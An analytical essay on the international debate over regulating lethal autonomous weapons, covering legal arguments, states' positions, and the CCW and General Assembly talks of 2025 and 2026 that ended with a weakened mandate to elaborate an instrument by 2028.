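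Perrin takes similar measures from the November 2024 rolling text. Weapons would have to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and people would have to oversee important decisions such as identifying or engaging a target. States would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and would avoid using LAWS in places crowded with civilians. Operators would be able to deactivate a weapon, and the weapon would not be able to change its own mission. Other measures deal with bias in AI.

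Perrin calls these proposals valuable but does not discuss what they leave out. Article 36 (2025) found two main omissions in a version from later that month. The draft did not clearly require users to adequately understand a system and its likely effects where they use it. Requiring this goes further than requiring an explainable weapon, because an engineer may be able to explain a system that the officer launching it does not understand. The draft also dealt too little with weapons that target people.

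There is good evidence that the rules are not specific enough. *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that "much uncertainty" remained about how IHL applies to these weapons after a decade of talks. In the Harpy example, a lawyer can name the relevant rules and still not know whether nine unsupervised hours are too many, whereas a treaty could set a limit.

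Perrin does not discuss the contrary view, which the United States took in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), calling the law of war "a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. The precedent of landmines would have helped Perrin's case. General rules already applied to mines, but states still found it necessary to restrict them in 1980, tighten the restrictions in 1996 and ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. The ICRC reports a vast fall in mine victims since the ban, although some military powers have been reluctant to give the weapons up.

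The clearest missing rule is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using them would not risk serious violations, but it still asks for a new ban because no existing rule prohibits these weapons as a class. The 2020 attack on Haftar's retreating fighters in Libya could show what a ban would change. Retreating fighters are generally lawful targets unless they surrender or are incapacitated, so an autonomous attack on them might have been legal in 2020 but illegal under the proposed ban. However, nobody has established that the attack was autonomous, which weakens the example as support for Perrin's argument.

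Perrin gives less evidence on enforcement. He notes that states and individuals, including commanders, can already be responsible for unlawful attacks, but he gives no example of a court or government trying to apply these rules to LAWS and failing. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya documented a failure to enforce a different law, a binding UN arms embargo. It held Türkiye responsible for breaching the embargo by supplying the Kargu-2, and called the embargo "totally ineffective". Türkiye and other governments had not given the panel the detailed information it asked for.

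A new treaty could meet the same resistance. None of the measures on Perrin's list provides for inspections or an international body to investigate suspected violations. As Kallenborn pointed out after the Libya report, a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not a person is flying it, so investigators would probably need the drone's software or its operator's records. The state that used the drone would usually hold both.

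## States' positions on a treaty and the talks of 2025 and 2026

States have not agreed to negotiate the treaty that Perrin called for. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the CCW gave themselves until 2028 to write an instrument on autonomous weapons, but they left open whether it would be binding. Most of them had wanted a stronger commitment, but Russia and the United States opposed one, and under the consensus rule a single objection was enough to block it.

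### Three camps

Eighteen days after Perrin's Insight came out, he and Masoud Zamani, a lecturer at the same university, sorted governments into three groups in the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025). Traditionalists think existing law is sufficient, prohibitionists want a treaty that bans LAWS altogether, and dualists want a treaty with two tiers.

The leading traditionalists are Israel, Russia and the United States. The United States argues that IHL does not forbid weapons that select and engage targets, and that no "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every situation. The second point is a good one. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to react and could lose the ship if a sailor had to approve every shot from Phalanx, while officers planning a strike on a house may have hours. But this point is an objection only to a treaty that requires the same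 control everywhere. The limits under discussion in Geneva, on targets, area and duration, could differ from weapon to weapon.

Russia sees "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions. It wants each state to restrict its own weapons through the reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires, and says states may decide how to conduct them. It accepts that people should have control over LAWS but would leave the form of control to governments. Under its wording, an "upper-level control system" may intervene instead of a human operator, which seems to allow one machine to supervise another. National reviews are a weak substitute for common rules because each government would be judging weapons it wants to use.

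Perrin and Zamani name Serbia and Kiribati as prohibitionists. Serbia objects to removing moral norms from warfare and warns that autonomous weapons may eventually have nuclear capabilities. Kiribati, which endured 33 nuclear tests between 1957 and 1962, proposes to ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The ban would not cover Harpy, which searches for radars. Many dualists want a similar ban in their first tier, so the two camps are closer than their names imply.

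The dualists include Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. They disagree about which weapons to ban. The Netherlands objects to weapons that can change their own task or goal without human approval, while France and Germany put more weight on an operator's ability to intervene in real time. Harpy would pass the Dutch test because its task never changes, but would probably fail the French and German one because nobody can call it back. For the second tier, Italy suggests testing weapons and training operators, or limiting the weapons' targets and the duration, area and scale of their use.

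Traditionalists and dualists agree more than their votes suggest, since both think that some uses of LAWS are unlawful and that others are acceptable under conditions. They disagree about whether current law already separates the two well enough. The same disagreement came up in November 2026, when diplomats argued over whether a new protocol should mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, or should also add to it.

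### The case for new rules

The ICRC is the most influential advocate outside government for a treaty. In June 2026 the ICRC (2026) asked states to strengthen the rolling text, to reaffirm the urgency of negotiations in the General Assembly, and to launch talks on a new CCW protocol at the convention's review conference in November. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the ICRC and UN Secretary-General Guterres seek to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that target people. The ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, though Guterres has at times called for a global ban.

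The ICRC's main legal argument is that IHL restricts these weapons but "does not provide all the answers". ICRC material from the same campaign also makes a practical argument to governments and arms makers, that clear rules would spare developers expensive redesigns and legal risk. This should appeal to any country that buys weapons from abroad or fights alongside allies, since they would all follow the same standard. It appeals less to a government that expects to lead in the technology and would rather avoid new limits.

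Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on August 25, 2026, warning in the text published by the ICRC that responsibility for errors and violations would become harder to establish without specific prohibitions. The argument about accountability is weaker than the one about clarity. Commanders are already responsible for unlawful attacks, and a treaty would make it easier to hold them to account only if it also required states to keep and share records.

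The appeal also warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as quoted by The Irish Times (2026). It is uncertain whether anyone has crossed that line. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly. Activists say armed drones that can strike independently have already had limited use in conflict zones. Both statements can be true, because it is hard to prove afterwards that a drone chose its own target, as the argument over the Kargu-2 in Libya showed.

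Governments that oppose new law reply that they can control these weapons themselves. The United States largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with IHL, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian. The Pentagon has set up its own working group on autonomous weapons. National controls are quicker to introduce than a treaty and can take account of technical detail, but a government can relax them at any time, and other states have no say.

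### From New York to Geneva, May 2025 to October 2026

The consultations that the General Assembly had ordered took place in New York on May 12 and 13, 2025. They were open to states outside the CCW, which could not take part as full members in Geneva, but the meeting was informal and could not adopt rules. The GGE continued to do the drafting, and its Dutch chair issued a new version of the rolling text the same week.

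Support for negotiating on the basis of that text grew over the next sixteen months. In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by campaigners who monitor governments' positions. By November, 44 states had signed a working paper making the same case. The chair revised the text again in December, and at the March 2026 session 41 countries backed negotiations, 26 of them for the first time. Many of these new supporters joined through a statement by the African Group. By September 4, 2026, the number of states in favor had reached 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

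Russia and the United States, which oppose a treaty, were among the five countries that spoke most often in March. In the last session, only they and South Korea had made ten or more statements by the final morning. A state that doesn't want a treaty still has good reason to work on the draft when nothing can pass without its consent.

The last session ran from August 31 to September 5. The Dutch foreign minister said that all 128 parties agreed to a text, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text is part of an expert group's report and is not binding. It includes a definition of LAWS, which states had failed to agree on for a decade. The rolling text of November 2024 had described a system that can identify or select a target and engage it "without intervention by a human user". It also allowed that description to be changed later and some types of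 system to be excluded.

States agreed on the September report, but Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it heavily watered down and blames both countries. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so he had reason to be disappointed. But his complaint affects how to read the figure of 76, because those states had endorsed versions of the text from before or at the start of the last session, and some of them may have liked the final version less.

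Other counts from these months measure different things, and campaigners and journalists often cite them without saying which.

| Date in 2026 | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| October | 163 | A General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons |
| By September 4 | 130 | A binding instrument, in general terms |
| Mid-November | 98 | A binding instrument, as counted during the CCW conference |
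| By September 4 | 76 | Negotiations based on the GGE's text |
| October 22 | 50 | A strict negotiating mandate |

The highest figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and refers to a vote in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The full Assembly gave 166 votes in December 2024, but attendance differs between the two bodies, so the drop probably means little. The November count is also from the campaign, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Support generally shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific, since a government can vote for a resolution or speak warmly of a treaty without agreeing to a timetable.

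The 50 states proposed a timetable in a plan led by Ireland. France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico signed it, but the United Kingdom did not. Under the plan, an expert group would meet three times in 2027, for 25 days in all, and deliver a draft protocol by the end of that year's talks.

### The conference of November 2026

The review conference opened in Geneva on November 16. Russia immediately blocked the agenda, and its procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal meetings. A clear majority still supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. A smaller group wanted to finish negotiations within a year, as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed before the meeting.

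Løvold describes how the proposal then lost its content. By Thursday evening, all its main parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use for words they have not agreed on. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" to "protocol". Another passage suggested that the protocol would mostly clarify or codify existing law and add rules only "where necessary", which is close to the traditionalists' view that there is little to add.

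On Friday afternoon, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", a term few could explain. Overnight this became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. the draft still included an instruction to negotiate and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and its chief delegate is said to have insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. By 3:30 both had been removed from the draft. The conference decided that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

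The change of verb may matter less than it seemed during the night's argument. UN bodies have used "elaborate" for ordinary treaty-making, including in the mandate for the cybercrime convention that the General Assembly adopted in 2024. But that mandate was explicitly for a convention. The loss of "protocol" is more serious, because a CCW protocol is a treaty and an "instrument" could be a declaration. Supporters of binding rules will have to win the argument for a treaty again by 2028, and any party can block them.

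Accounts of the final night mostly concern Russian objections. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also says that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, though it lists the United States and Israel alongside Russia as opponents of binding rules. It is hard to tell how far the United States would have gone by itself, because it did not have to use its own veto while Russia was refusing to compromise.

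Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the meeting, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". This seems fair, since the GGE's mandate was about to expire and the conference could have ended with no further talks.

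States missed the target that Guterres and Spoljaric had set in 2023, a treaty by the end of 2026, when Guterres leaves office. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, on the failure: "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Slow diplomacy was part of the problem, but 25 days of talks in 2027 would not have been slow. The larger obstacle was that some governments do not want the treaty.

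### Would the General Assembly do better?

Under consensus, a state can object to the agenda, the mandate, the text or its adoption, so it has several chances to stop a treaty. It can also win concessions by threatening to object. This favours governments that are content to see the talks fail, because those that want a result have to keep conceding more. According to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the CCW has produced no new law on weapons for 30 years.

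The consensus rule has an advantage. If the CCW did adopt a protocol, the countries that make many of these weapons would have accepted its full text. They would still have to ratify it, but they could hardly complain that others had written it without them.

The General Assembly could open negotiations by a vote, and no single state could prevent it. In 2013 the Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by a large majority, a few days after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked it at a conference that worked by consensus. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons do not yet have a finished treaty, so they would need the Assembly to start a negotiation, which is a bigger step than approving a text.

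Russia, Israel and the United States, the states whose participation matters most, could stay out of the treaty, and it would then not bind them. Perrin and Zamani accept this and point to the treaties on anti-personnel mines and nuclear weapons, which many but not all states have joined. The mine ban has changed behaviour widely, even though China, Russia and the United States never joined. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them, and none has disarmed because of it.

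Autonomous weapons probably fall in between. Mines were cheap, old and of limited value to the strongest armies, and their victims were easy to see. Major powers expect much more from autonomy, and it is harder to show that a machine chose a particular victim. A ban on targeting people might still create a stigma, as the mine ban did, and arms makers that want to sell to member states would have to take it into account. A treaty from New York is therefore more likely than one from Geneva, but at first it would mainly restrain countries already inclined to be careful.

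Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty must now leave the CCW. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider another forum. The Geneva decision makes such a move awkward, because governments that prefer to wait can say that talks will continue until 2028. Perrin and Zamani also mention the possibility of regional treaties, which would be easier to agree on but would leave out most of the likely users.

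### Non-binding rules and targeting software

Some governments have worked more on political commitments than on treaties. In February 2023 the United States launched its political declaration on military AI in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). States that endorse the declaration agree to use military AI in line with international law, test it, train its users, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. REAIM summits followed in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

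In September 2025, a commission of experts that advises REAIM made more specific proposals, which do not bind governments. According to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, the commission wanted human responsibility built into military AI from design to use, a permanent dialogue among states, and a rule that AI may never authorise a nuclear strike.

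The advantage of soft law is that a state can accept it quickly and without ratification. New Zealand supports non-binding guidelines as a step towards a treaty, and Perrin and Zamani suggest that such guidelines could in time help to form customary law. For that to happen, states that consider themselves bound would have to follow them consistently, including some that have these weapons. American policy has been moving in the opposite direction. The 2025 National Security Strategy promises that the United States will dominate autonomous weapons, and in January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set out a strategy to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI, according to CIGI. The 2023 declaration came from the previous administration and did not bind the next one to the same priorities.

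REAIM and the declaration cover military AI in general, which gives them a wider scope than the talks in Geneva. Software that recommends targets to an officer, who then approves each strike, is not a LAWS under the working definition, because a person decides before force is applied. A treaty on LAWS could therefore exclude such software, even if the officer has only seconds to check each recommendation and nearly always agrees. Whether such approval should count as human intervention is disputed, and Perrin and Zamani report that states understand "intervention" and "human control" in different ways. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, included "AI in the targeting cycle" in her criticism of the November result. IHL, including the duty to verify targets, applies to strikes made with this software in any case.
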